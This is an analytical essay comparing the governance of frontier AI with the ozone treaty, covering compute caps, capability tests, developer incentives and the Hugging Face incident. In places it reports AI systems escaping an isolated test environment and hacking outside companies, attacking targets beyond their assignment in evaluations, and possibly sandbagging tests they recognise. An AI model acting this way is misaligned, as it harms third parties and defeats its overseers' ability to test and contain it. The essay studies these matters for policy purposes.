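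Ressa told reporters that the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety* describes procedures under which Bengio's authors are asked to record where and why experts disagree. Bengio leads both efforts, so governments are less likely to face competing reviews like those that confused the ozone debate in 1980. But the second report is also a weaker check on the first than a separate group's report would be.

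AI assessments go out of date much faster than ozone assessments did. In the earlier illustration, the stock of CFCs in the air grew by less than 6 per cent a year, so an assessment several years old still gave a fair estimate of the amount. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of the software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months, which at the faster rate is eightfold growth in a year. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain that they added interim updates to their annual report for this reason. The second update, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), came out in November 2025 and dealt with technical safeguards and risk management.

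Access to data is a bigger weakness. The UN panel reports that companies largely design the safety tests of their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the results developers choose to share. Ozone scientists also relied on companies for CFC production figures, but they could check those figures against measurements of the air, which is how they detected the illegal production of CFC-11. Researchers have no comparable way to check which models a company has trained.

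American rules do little to change this. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order under which developers may voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order does not say what officials should test. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, the news agency ANI reported. This could help a good deal, though the companies could withdraw the access.

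The assessments also have no negotiation to inform. The UN panel reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. But the Dialogue is a forum for discussion, with a mandate for only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027. Officials quoted in Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* stressed that it should complement existing initiatives and that its remit excludes military AI. The panel cannot study military uses either. The United States took part only at working level, as Tanner and colleagues note.

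The panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Watson took much the same view in the 1980s. But ozone negotiators could ask modellers to compare particular schedules of cuts, as they did at Würzburg in 1987. Nobody is negotiating similar schedules for AI, so the panel has no proposals to compare.

### Training compute as the controlled quantity

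Chlorine in the stratosphere was unusually convenient to regulate. Scientists could measure it, add up the contributions of different chemicals, and use a mechanism that nearly all of them accepted to calculate how much ozone it would destroy. The calculation did not predict the Antarctic ozone hole, but it linked a tonne of CFCs to a specific kind of damage.

The nearest physical equivalent in AI is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. For 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens:

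6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

Lawmakers already use training compute as a measure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Compute is also concentrated enough to track. In 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15 per cent, according to the United Nations panel. Several stages of chip production each have a single company that supplies at least 80 per cent of the world market.

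But two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in what they can do. The panel attributes recent progress partly to new training techniques and to letting models use more compute when they answer, and a limit on training compute would not account for either.

The earlier arithmetic for a CFC freeze has a counterpart here. Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, and that governments freeze the compute allowed for any one model at C. After *t* years, the largest permitted model is as capable as one that would originally have needed:

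C × 2^t

After three years that is 8C. Governments would have to halve the permitted amount every year just to hold ability steady. The halving time here is invented for the example. Nobody knows what it will be for future methods, whereas chemists could estimate the lifetime of CFC-12.

The treaty weights each chemical by its power to destroy ozone. Regulators would also need similar weights for AI models, perhaps with a lower weight for a model that predicts protein structures than for one that writes code and acts on its own. There is no accepted method for calculating these weights.

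The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) proposes tradable permits for frontier compute, enforced by random audits and escalating penalties. EPA once favoured tradable permits for CFCs. Trading can minimise the cost of staying under a cap, but somebody must first choose the cap. For CFCs, officials could calculate that an 85 per cent cut would stop chlorine from building up. Without a comparable calculation for AI, the first cap would be mostly a political choice.

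### Task length and its ceiling

METR measures ability more directly. Its testers give AI systems tasks, mostly in software, and estimate how long skilled people need for each one. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the figure at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November.

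The trend depends on where the measurement starts. METR found a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, but about seven months for 2019 to 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, using a stricter version of the measure that requires 80 per cent success, found a little over four months. In one year these rates multiply the horizon by:

seven months: 2^(12/7) ≈ 3

four months: 2^(12/4) = 8

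89 days: 2^(365/89) ≈ 17

If the trend continues, models that start at 16-hour tasks would reach tasks of about a working month (167 hours) in about ten months at the fastest rate and about two years at the slowest. At any of these rates, they would get there before negotiators finished a regulation that takes three years to negotiate.

METR has also had to correct its figures. In March 2026 it fixed a problem in its modelling, which lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. At a doubling time of 89 days, that shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about a month. The revisions to the ozone forecasts were far larger.

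The test's upper limit is a bigger problem. METR found in the spring of 2026 that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but it warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model completes almost every task, there are too few failures to show where its success rate would drop to half. The measure is therefore least reliable for the strongest models, which regulators most need to understand. METR could write longer tasks, but it would also have to measure how long people take to do them, which is slow and expensive.

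A time horizon also has no agreed connection to harm. A model that can complete a two-day programming job might repair a hospital's computer system or break into it. METR's figure shows how much work the model can do without help, but not which of these uses becomes more likely, or by how much.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is meant to supply that connection by pairing a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, with what should happen when a model acquires it. The most prominent developers have adopted such thresholds and begun to restrict models that exceed them. But the United Nations panel points out that the developers define the thresholds themselves, without standard tests or outside verification.

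The tests quickly stop being useful. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. If a legislature had set a warning level of 50 per cent in January 2025, developers would have passed it before most legislatures could have put the law into force. In June 2026 Epoch AI, which maintains the test, published corrections to 42 per cent of the problems. Ozone modellers also had to replace faulty reaction speeds, but the corrected values remained useful for years.

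Models may also have seen the test answers during training, which makes them look more capable than they are. Underestimating a model is more dangerous. The panel warns that some models can recognise when they are being tested and could deliberately perform worse, either on instructions or on their own initiative. Ozone scientists never had to allow for this, because CFC molecules don't change how they react when they are being studied. One response is to examine a model's internal workings for signs of deception, but outside testers can do that with a closed model only if the developer gives them deep access.

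Even an honest test result applies only to the setup tested. The panel recommends evaluating the whole system, including the tools a model can use and the people using it. A company may later connect an approved model to a bank's software or a chemistry laboratory. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), other people can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it.

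Simulated attacks come closer to measuring harm. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web, the model carried out an unrequested attack in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on. Both models faced the same kind of test, so comparing their rates is informative. But the percentage does not predict how often the model would attack in ordinary use with its safeguards on, just as the speed of a reaction in the laboratory was not enough to calculate the loss of ozone.

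Governments could instead count the harm that has already happened. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) uses OECD data to show documented AI incidents rising nearly twentyfold, from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. But over the same period, more people were using AI and more journalists were writing about it. Unless someone grades incidents by severity, the count also gives a mistaken chatbot answer the same weight as a serious attack. An incident rate per million uses would be better, but companies hold most of the usage data, and the United Nations panel notes that these companies have no common standard for analysing it without exposing users' private information.

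### How far the experts disagree

Forecasters differ widely over when the most capable systems will arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. The survey used a demanding definition, which required AI to outperform a highly skilled professional in every occupation that is not mainly physical. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032 as of July 2026.

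Part of that gap comes from different definitions, and the two groups of forecasters also differ. The institute thinks recent test results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. None of these dates is a forecast of harm, because people who expect general AI in 2032 may still disagree about whether anyone can control it.

The UN panel found that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop dangerous biological agents, but that the extent of the danger remains poorly understood. Even AI's present effects on jobs are hard to predict from the technology alone. Among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell by about 15 per cent in relative terms, while Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. A given loss of ozone lets through roughly the same extra ultraviolet light over either country, but the same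 AI product can have different consequences depending on how employers and governments respond.

Ozone scientists also disagreed in 1986, and their forecasts had changed a lot over the previous ten years. But they were all calculating the same quantity, and their models gave similar results when they used the same inputs. If a result changed, chemists could usually identify the reaction responsible. When someone forecasting AI moves a date from 2050 to 2035, colleagues can't check the change by remeasuring a single constant.

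The comparison with ozone is less discouraging because AI experts agree about several things even though their forecasts differ, much as ozone experts agreed about the upper stratosphere while they argued over the total loss. Participants at a July 2026 meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues saw the two international reports converging on a common list of risks, including biological threats, cyberattacks and disruption of work. Both reports describe gaps in how developers measure and reduce risk before release. The United Nations panel adds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. These findings justify caution, but they do not show how strict a limit would need to be.

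### Thresholds modelled on the ozone treaty

In a reply to a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, Josephine Schwab, who has written about AI and climate governance, argues that the Montreal Protocol worked because scientists gave policymakers specific, measurable indicators. She would therefore make capability thresholds legally binding conditions for deployment, building on evaluations like METR's. A developer whose model crossed a threshold could not release it until it met the condition. Schwab concedes that the speed of AI development has made such benchmarks hard to set.

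Contrary to her account of Montreal, no measured threshold triggered the 1987 controls, and countries settled on the 50 per cent cut by bargaining. The treaty also limited inputs to the damage, through the production and consumption of chemicals, so a cap on compute would resemble it more closely than a test of what a finished model can do.

The 1977 American law that let EPA act on a reasonable expectation of harm is a better ozone precedent for her proposal. An AI law could use the same standard and require a developer to hold back a model if the available tests gave good reason to expect serious danger. Officials could then update the tests as they became outdated, without asking legislators to set a new number each time. The standard's weakness showed in 1981, when falling estimates of ozone loss made it easy for a reluctant administration to do nothing.

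Schwab also wants an AI agreement to make leaving costly, for instance by setting conditions on market access, as Montreal did with its trade limits. Customs officers could check a refrigerator for CFCs, but much of what AI produces is more like the electronics that were made with CFCs but contained none. A piece of software or a legal brief may carry no sign of which model wrote it. It would be easier to restrict access to the model itself or to the chips it runs on.

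Others reject the comparison. One commenter, in a discussion of short posts by Tom Dlal on the same forum, calls ozone "an example of an exceptionally easy problem to solve", with few factories and easy substitutes, and a poor guide to AI. Another replies that only a handful of companies train frontier models. Supporters of a fossil-fuel phase-out face the same objection, and *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* disputes the claim that ozone was easy. It notes that the treaty's goals were at first out of reach, yet industry changed with almost no disruption to consumers. Dugoua's patent data are also evidence against the idea that substitutes were already available. A technical body like the treaty's could review exemptions from AI thresholds, though the dispute over methyl bromide shows how a powerful government can press for generous exemptions.

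The science seems to have been easier for ozone than it is for AI. Some enthusiasts for the comparison obscure this difference by simplifying the history. According to the description of *The Crisis That United Humanity*, an episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention about AI with the ozone scientist Susan Solomon, 198 UN members signed an agreement in 1987 to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals. The UN has never had that many members, and the governments that signed in 1987 agreed only to halve their use of CFCs. They could start with a modest cut because they could measure CFC use and lower the limit later.

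Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that apply lessons from nuclear technology to AI. She found that such comparisons can help even where the technologies differ, partly by showing which policies would not transfer. The joint assessments used for ozone transfer to AI fairly well, but the accounting in tonnes does not.

Treaty negotiators can no longer safely assume that all frontier developers are in one country, as did the commenter who replied that there are few of them. By the United Nations panel's count, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese institutions produced 35. A binding threshold would need tests that both governments accepted, and each government would have to let someone else check the results.

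## Whether AI developers have a reason to accept limits

When DuPont accepted limits on CFCs in 1986, it was the largest seller of them, but CFCs barely made money and the company feared strict rules at home. By late 2026 senior people at the two leading AI developers were also asking for limits, but their product was selling well.

### Few sellers and a growing business

Frontier AI may be even more concentrated than the CFC industry, in which DuPont had only about a quarter of world sales. The newsletter writer Alberto judges in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up.

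But AI companies compete more directly than CFC producers did. CFC producers mostly sold near their factories, while an AI customer can switch to a supplier on another continent because nothing has to be shipped. The analyst Benedict Evans wrote in *How will OpenAI compete?* (February 2026) that OpenAI had no unique technology and no clear competitive lead. A company in that position could lose customers quickly if it held back a model and its rivals did not.

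Foreign competitors are also close behind. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. If American developers stopped and Chinese developers kept their pace, the lead would be gone in about seven months.

AI developers seem to differ most from DuPont in their profits, since DuPont earned only thin margins on CFCs. In 2026 the programmer Simon Willison passed on a strong rumour that Anthropic was about to have its first profitable quarter, and stories of employers surprised by the size of their AI bills. If the rumour is right, Anthropic had lost money until then, but investors were paying for growth. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that xAI raised $20 billion in one funding round and that Anthropic filed a draft for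 a possible stock-market listing. A limit on the next model would threaten the growth those investors expect. DuPont could give up Freon and keep 98 per cent of its revenue, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have no comparable business to fall back on.

Developers face a threat of stricter domestic rules. In a letter to California's governor, OpenAI (2025) complained of a patchwork of state laws, with about 1,000 bills moving through state legislatures. It asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's code of practice. It also argued that Chinese companies would ignore state laws and benefit from the confusion. DuPont had argued in much the same way for a single rule that covered its competitors. OpenAI has since asked for mandatory national requirements. The Democrats' gains in the November 2026 elections made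 a federal law more likely, though President Trump opposes broad restrictions. The pressure on AI developers is still weaker than the pressure on CFC producers in 1987, when EPA had a court-ordered deadline for its decision on CFCs.

Limits on AI would also apply to products that developers don't yet sell, whereas the Montreal Protocol restricted chemicals that DuPont was already selling. OpenAI thinks that AI at about today's level "should diffuse everywhere" and wants special oversight for much stronger systems. Developers could accept such a limit and keep their current sales.

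The form of the limit would matter a good deal to the leading developer. Under a fixed ceiling, the leader would have to stop while the others caught up, until they all sold similar products and competed on price, as CFC producers did. A rule that slowed every developer by the same proportion would let the leader stay ahead.

### What could replace a frontier model

In 1986 chemical companies had no finished replacement for CFCs, but they knew which molecules to try. Frontier AI models have several possible replacements, though each can do only some of what the models do.

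Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose that a single international facility build the most advanced AI and that governments ban such work everywhere else. The ban would not cover narrow systems, which do one kind of task, such as medical imaging or fraud detection. They expect the facility to begin with scientific tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A narrow system can replace a general model where the task is well defined, but it cannot take a loosely worded request, read the relevant documents, write a program and then explain the result to a customer. A company would need many narrow systems to replace one general model, and staff to pass work between them.

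Other designs would keep the broad knowledge and leave out the goals. Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" is meant to explain how the world works and estimate how likely statements are to be true, without pursuing aims of its own. It could replace a frontier model as a research adviser or forecaster, or check whether another AI's planned action was dangerous. It would not carry out the work, so a customer who wanted software repaired would still need somebody to do the repair. Someone could also connect its advice to a program that acts on it, which would bring back much of the original danger.

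Developers could instead keep current models and add stronger safeguards, such as filters, monitoring and restricted access. These would preserve almost everything customers pay for, though they would refuse requests from some legitimate users, such as security researchers. Finke describes a trial of one such filter, constitutional classifiers. Testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers to ten questions. They often got some, but nobody got all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people got all ten within five days.

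Adding safeguards to an AI model is more like improving a refrigerator's seals than replacing its coolant, because the dangerous ability stays in the model and becomes available if the safeguards fail. Filters on customers' requests also don't cover a developer's own experiments. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Losing some ability can cost a customer far more than a dearer refrigerant did. In the earlier example, a coolant at ten times the price added $4.50 to a $600 refrigerator. Now suppose that an employer gives an AI agent 1,000 tasks and pays a person $50 to redo each failure. The ordinary model completes 90 per cent of the tasks and the safer one completes 80 per cent:

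ordinary model: 100 failures × $50 = $5,000

safer model: 200 failures × $50 = $10,000

The safer model must cost $5 less per task to be as good a deal for the employer as the ordinary one. If the ordinary model costs less than $5 a task, the employer would choose it even if the safer one were free. These figures are invented, but they show why developers cannot count on customers to pay for safety. If the law banned the ordinary model, the employer would compare the safer one with a human worker instead, and might find it good value.

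### Whether safer AI resembles the move away from CFCs

Hausenloy and colleagues cite the ozone treaty as a precedent for switching to a safer technology, saying that the world moved from CFCs to "the safer HFC technology". They expect safer AI to carry a "safety tax" in lost ability, and they concede that the alternative designs they mention could not compete with ordinary models given more computing power. The comparison is right about the market, because substitutes for CFCs also could not compete until governments made CFCs scarce.

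HFCs were only one of several replacements for CFCs, and governments later had to restrict HFCs too because they warm the climate.

Chemists could also tell from an HFC's formula that it contained no chlorine. Nobody can tell from an AI system's design whether it is safe, and Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little empirical evidence for the safer designs so far. Research on HFCs never made CFCs more destructive, but they warn that research on safer AI could make the largest models far more powerful. If scientists learn to get today's abilities from a much smaller model, which is easier to understand, another developer could apply the same method to the largest ones. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want the facility to vet its findings before sharing them.

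The biggest difference is who would gain from the substitute. Montreal left the market for new refrigerants to private companies, which gave DuPont a reason to accept the treaty. MAGIC would reserve advanced AI for one international facility and share the benefits among member countries. It would ban all other training runs above a suggested limit of 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Training the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculation would take six times that many operations. A company that invented a safe design could not train a large version of it, so it would lack the commercial reason DuPont had to accept limits.

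### What the developers have asked for

OpenAI's leaders were already asking for international oversight in 2023. Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model for regulating AI* describes their proposal for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The new body would inspect and audit the most advanced AI systems and could restrict their use. Models below a high threshold would not need licences or audits.

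The requests became more urgent in 2026. In July, employees of frontier developers published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that he had been troubled to realise that machines would become smarter than people in his lifetime. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* quotes his view that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He wanted more voluntary slowdowns until the industry had shared safety requirements.

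Later that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that developers must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He was worried because AI had begun to help build its successors, and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

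- Each developer gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Amodei said that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back a product. A treaty or statute would remove that obstacle. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counts five in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026): risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and pacing in general.

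On 22 November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested a common unit for setting limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text or code that it has not seen. OpenAI tracks its logarithm, also called the loss:

loss = −(average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability is e^(−loss):

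GPT-3.5, loss 0.99: e^(−0.99) ≈ 0.37

GPT-4, loss 0.91: e^(−0.91) ≈ 0.40

a recent model, loss 0.76: e^(−0.76) ≈ 0.47

The differences in loss look small, but The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the model at 0.76 began answering long-open mathematical questions. Pachocki expects more new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

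Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit that none of them will cross until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Further limits would follow, but he did not specify the first limit or a date. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal came from only one company.

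A limit based on perplexity would register improvements in efficiency that a limit on training compute would miss, but perplexity measures only the first stage of training. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's score hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable through later stages of training and step-by-step reasoning. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed most of that progress.

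Companies also cannot yet compare their scores, because OpenAI measured its figures on its own internal code and other developers use different data. Microsoft's AI chief made this objection, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The Montreal negotiators, by contrast, had an agreed weight for each CFC. Pachocki acknowledges the difficulty but thinks developers could find comparable measures if they committed to openness.

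### Concern or commercial advantage

Some readers take these appeals as marketing. Alberto mentions the view that Amodei's September essay was a ploy ahead of Anthropic's share sale, and Quartz said his earlier essay, from January 2026, also read like "a positioning statement". To warn that a product may soon be dangerously powerful is also to tell investors that it is powerful. Rules can also protect leading developers, since audits and evaluators cost small developers a larger share of their revenue. China's *Global Times* accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies".

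The companies have not slowed down much, either. Fortune (2026) reports that experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in mid-August, about three weeks before Pachocki's first essay. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk of xAI wrote that Amodei was right, but that research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about dangers that arise inside the companies.

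There is also evidence on the other side. OpenAI published figures that help its competitors judge its progress, and Mowshowitz, often a critic of the company, accepts that this was a real sacrifice. OpenAI also kept a significant number of training and testing jobs for its Astra models paused until they met stricter security rules. In both 2023 and 2025, it asked for smaller developers to be spared from regulation, which counts against the idea that it wants to crush small rivals, though its serious rivals are large. Pachocki's ceiling would also give competitors time to catch up with OpenAI.

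In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Saanya Ojha rejects the charge that Amodei is protecting his market position and thinks he feels a genuine duty to describe what is coming. She may be right, but an essay's tone is weak evidence of its author's motives. The costs the companies have already accepted are better evidence, and so far they have been small compared with the cost of giving up a new model while a rival sells one.

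DuPont asked for a limit while denying any immediate hazard, whereas Amodei and Pachocki describe a serious hazard and continue to build. Their behavior is consistent with a sincere belief that stopping alone would hand the market to somebody less careful, but also with mainly wanting the market. Either way, the developers' offer depends on others joining. Philippe Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, writes that voluntary limits "reward whoever ignores them", which is a good reason to doubt that the companies could keep to common limits without government enforcement.

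A limit with a safety milestone could give developers a commercial reason to do safety research, as limits on CFCs gave DuPont a commercial reason to research substitutes. If developers may build the next model only after they can monitor it properly, better monitoring would let them earn money from that model. The same reward would also tempt companies to meet the letter of the milestone as cheaply as possible. Finke expects them to put substantial effort into satisfying any such condition, whatever its purpose.

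### Trade limits for chips and models

The Montreal Protocol's members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. For AI, the obvious goods to restrict are the specialised chips used for training. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that members withhold those chips, their designs and the machines that make them from any country that has not joined or does not comply. Members would also keep a directory of chips to see where large numbers were collecting.

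Suppose that ignoring the limits would be worth $20 billion a year to a country with all the chips it wanted. If members cut its supply by 80 per cent, and its gains fall in proportion, staying out is worth:

0.2 × $20 billion = $4 billion

The country would join if membership were worth more than $4 billion a year, perhaps through access to other members' models. But a country that makes its own advanced chips would still gain the full $20 billion by staying out. Montreal's trade limits were similarly weak against countries that made CFCs mainly for their own people.

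Members could also stop their companies from selling the strongest models, or renting large amounts of computing power, to customers in non-member countries. They could refuse to let foreign developers sell models trained above the limit, which is closer to Montreal's ban on imported refrigerators. Border checks would not work on a model that anyone can download, so officials would have to monitor the businesses that use it.

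Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to strengthen protection against theft and unauthorised distillation (training a model on another model's answers). His stated aim is to stop China from overtaking the United States and its allies during a slowdown. The controls might slow Chinese developers, but they would not encourage China to join an agreement unless joining eased them. Montreal's import bans did give countries such an incentive, because a country could escape them by following the treaty's rules.

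### Checking the limit and deciding when it ends

A limit on training compute is the easiest kind to check. Hausenloy and colleagues note that cloud companies already record how much computing their customers use, and propose requiring those companies to block training runs above the limit. Governments would verify one another's enforcement. A country that trained a model secretly in its own data centre would be harder to catch.

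Finke discusses a stronger system in which each member holds a key to the others' AI data centres and can stop development by withholding it. The technology for this does not yet exist at scale, so Finke assumes governments would have to rely mainly on the risk to a country's reputation to deter cheating. The proposed members are the NATO countries and China.

Ending the limit is harder to plan than checking it, because governments would have to agree when AI had become safe enough. Finke surveyed nine treaties, including the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, and found that none specified conditions for ending the whole agreement. Governments could wait for expert consensus, but they might weigh the risks differently from the experts. They could instead wait for a period without serious AI accidents, but this would show only that the weaker, permitted models were safe. Anyone who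 wanted the limit to continue could also cause an accident on purpose.

Finke therefore recommends a five-year compute limit. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social disruption. The plan borrows from the Vienna Convention, which put research first and postponed restrictions. Finke would instead impose restrictions immediately and postpone only the rules for relaxing them, because AI develops much faster than ozone loss.

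The models would keep improving in the meantime. At the hypothetical rate from the earlier compute freeze example, a model at the limit could after five years do what once required 32 times as much compute.

Under Finke's proposal, a member could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened that member. Finke based that period on a scenario in which an outsider has bought enough chips to match the members and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so a member could leave in time to respond. The Montreal Protocol requires a year's notice, which no country has ever given. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, an outsider's systems could handle tasks eight times as long after a year, but only twice as long after four months.

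Such an easy exit would also make the limit less dependable for companies deciding what to invest in. The fixed end date would have the same effect, and Finke acknowledges that it would give lobbyists a target and let developers prepare to resume at full speed. After five years, if the members could not agree on conditions for relaxing the limit, they could extend it for two years or end it. Governments that wanted to keep the limit would have to win agreement again, whereas Montreal's second cut went ahead unless two-thirds of the parties voted to cancel it. Finke suggests that members could name a smaller group of governments whose agreement would be enough to move to the next phase.

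## Whether one discovery could do for AI what the ozone hole did

No limit on frontier AI will bind anyone until governments want one, and in late 2026 the American president did not. Supporters of limits often hope that an alarming discovery, one that experts did not expect and the public grasps at once, will change that, as many people believe the ozone hole did. A possible example came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems and nobody at OpenAI noticed for several days.

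### What made the ozone hole effective

Six things helped the hole to influence governments:

- It surprised the experts, who had forecast a slow thinning.
- Anyone could picture a hole in a shield.
- Other people could confirm it, from a second British station and from NASA's satellites.
- It pointed to a cause, chlorine, even before anyone had proved the connection.
- It seemed to threaten people personally, because less ozone meant more skin cancer.
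- A remedy was already under negotiation. Governments had set 1987 as their target before the public knew about the hole.

Findings without some of these features had much less effect. Shigeru Chubachi had surprising readings in 1984 but no map or second station. The British paper had data from a second station, but by Farman's account it made little impression until the satellite maps arrived. Methyl bromide had a known effect on ozone and an agreed phase-out date, but no picture. The map and the independent confirmation seem to have mattered a good deal, but there are too few cases to tell how much.

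Even all six together were not always enough, since the European Community was still resisting deep cuts at the end of 1986.

### How the Hugging Face intrusion compares

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems and meant to keep them in an isolated environment. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, according to Branch's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (2026). OpenAI had deliberately left off safeguards intended to contain them. Hugging Face reported the break-in first. About a week later, on 21 July, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

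More disclosures followed. An opinion piece in Common Dreams mentions further hacking incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* says OpenAI's agents had also hacked an Australian government data portal.

The intrusion surprised experts less than the discovery of the ozone hole, which had shown that forecasters were too optimistic. Researchers had warned for years that capable models might find and exploit weaknesses on their own, though many policymakers had treated this as a problem for later. The day after the admission, Rowe (2026) reported in *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company* that OpenAI itself expected such attacks "to become more commonplace". People were more surprised that the containment had failed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the incident the first security incident he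 had felt "very viscerally".

It was also hard to picture, because newspapers had nothing like the satellite map to print, and many readers had probably never heard of Hugging Face. The alarm peaked about seven weeks later, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Common Dreams reports that his post got 153 million views in 36 hours, though some viewers may not have read it and one person can account for several views. The gap was longer for ozone, as the *New York Times* printed the map about six months after the British paper. But the map showed measurements, whereas a sceptic could dismiss Coxon's warning as one man's opinion.

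The victim had detected the break-in itself, so nobody had to rely on OpenAI to know that it happened. The details were harder to check. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the FBI declined to comment and that others called for more transparency. Another country could measure ozone over Antarctica with its own instrument, but outsiders could study the agents' records only if OpenAI cooperated.

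The public knew within about a week whose software was responsible, whereas scientists needed more than two years to establish what had caused the ozone hole. But identifying the company did not settle what had gone wrong. OpenAI said the test prompted its models to attempt advanced attacks. Some people will conclude that the models slipped out of control and want limits on how capable models may become, while others will blame a careless test and want stronger containment.

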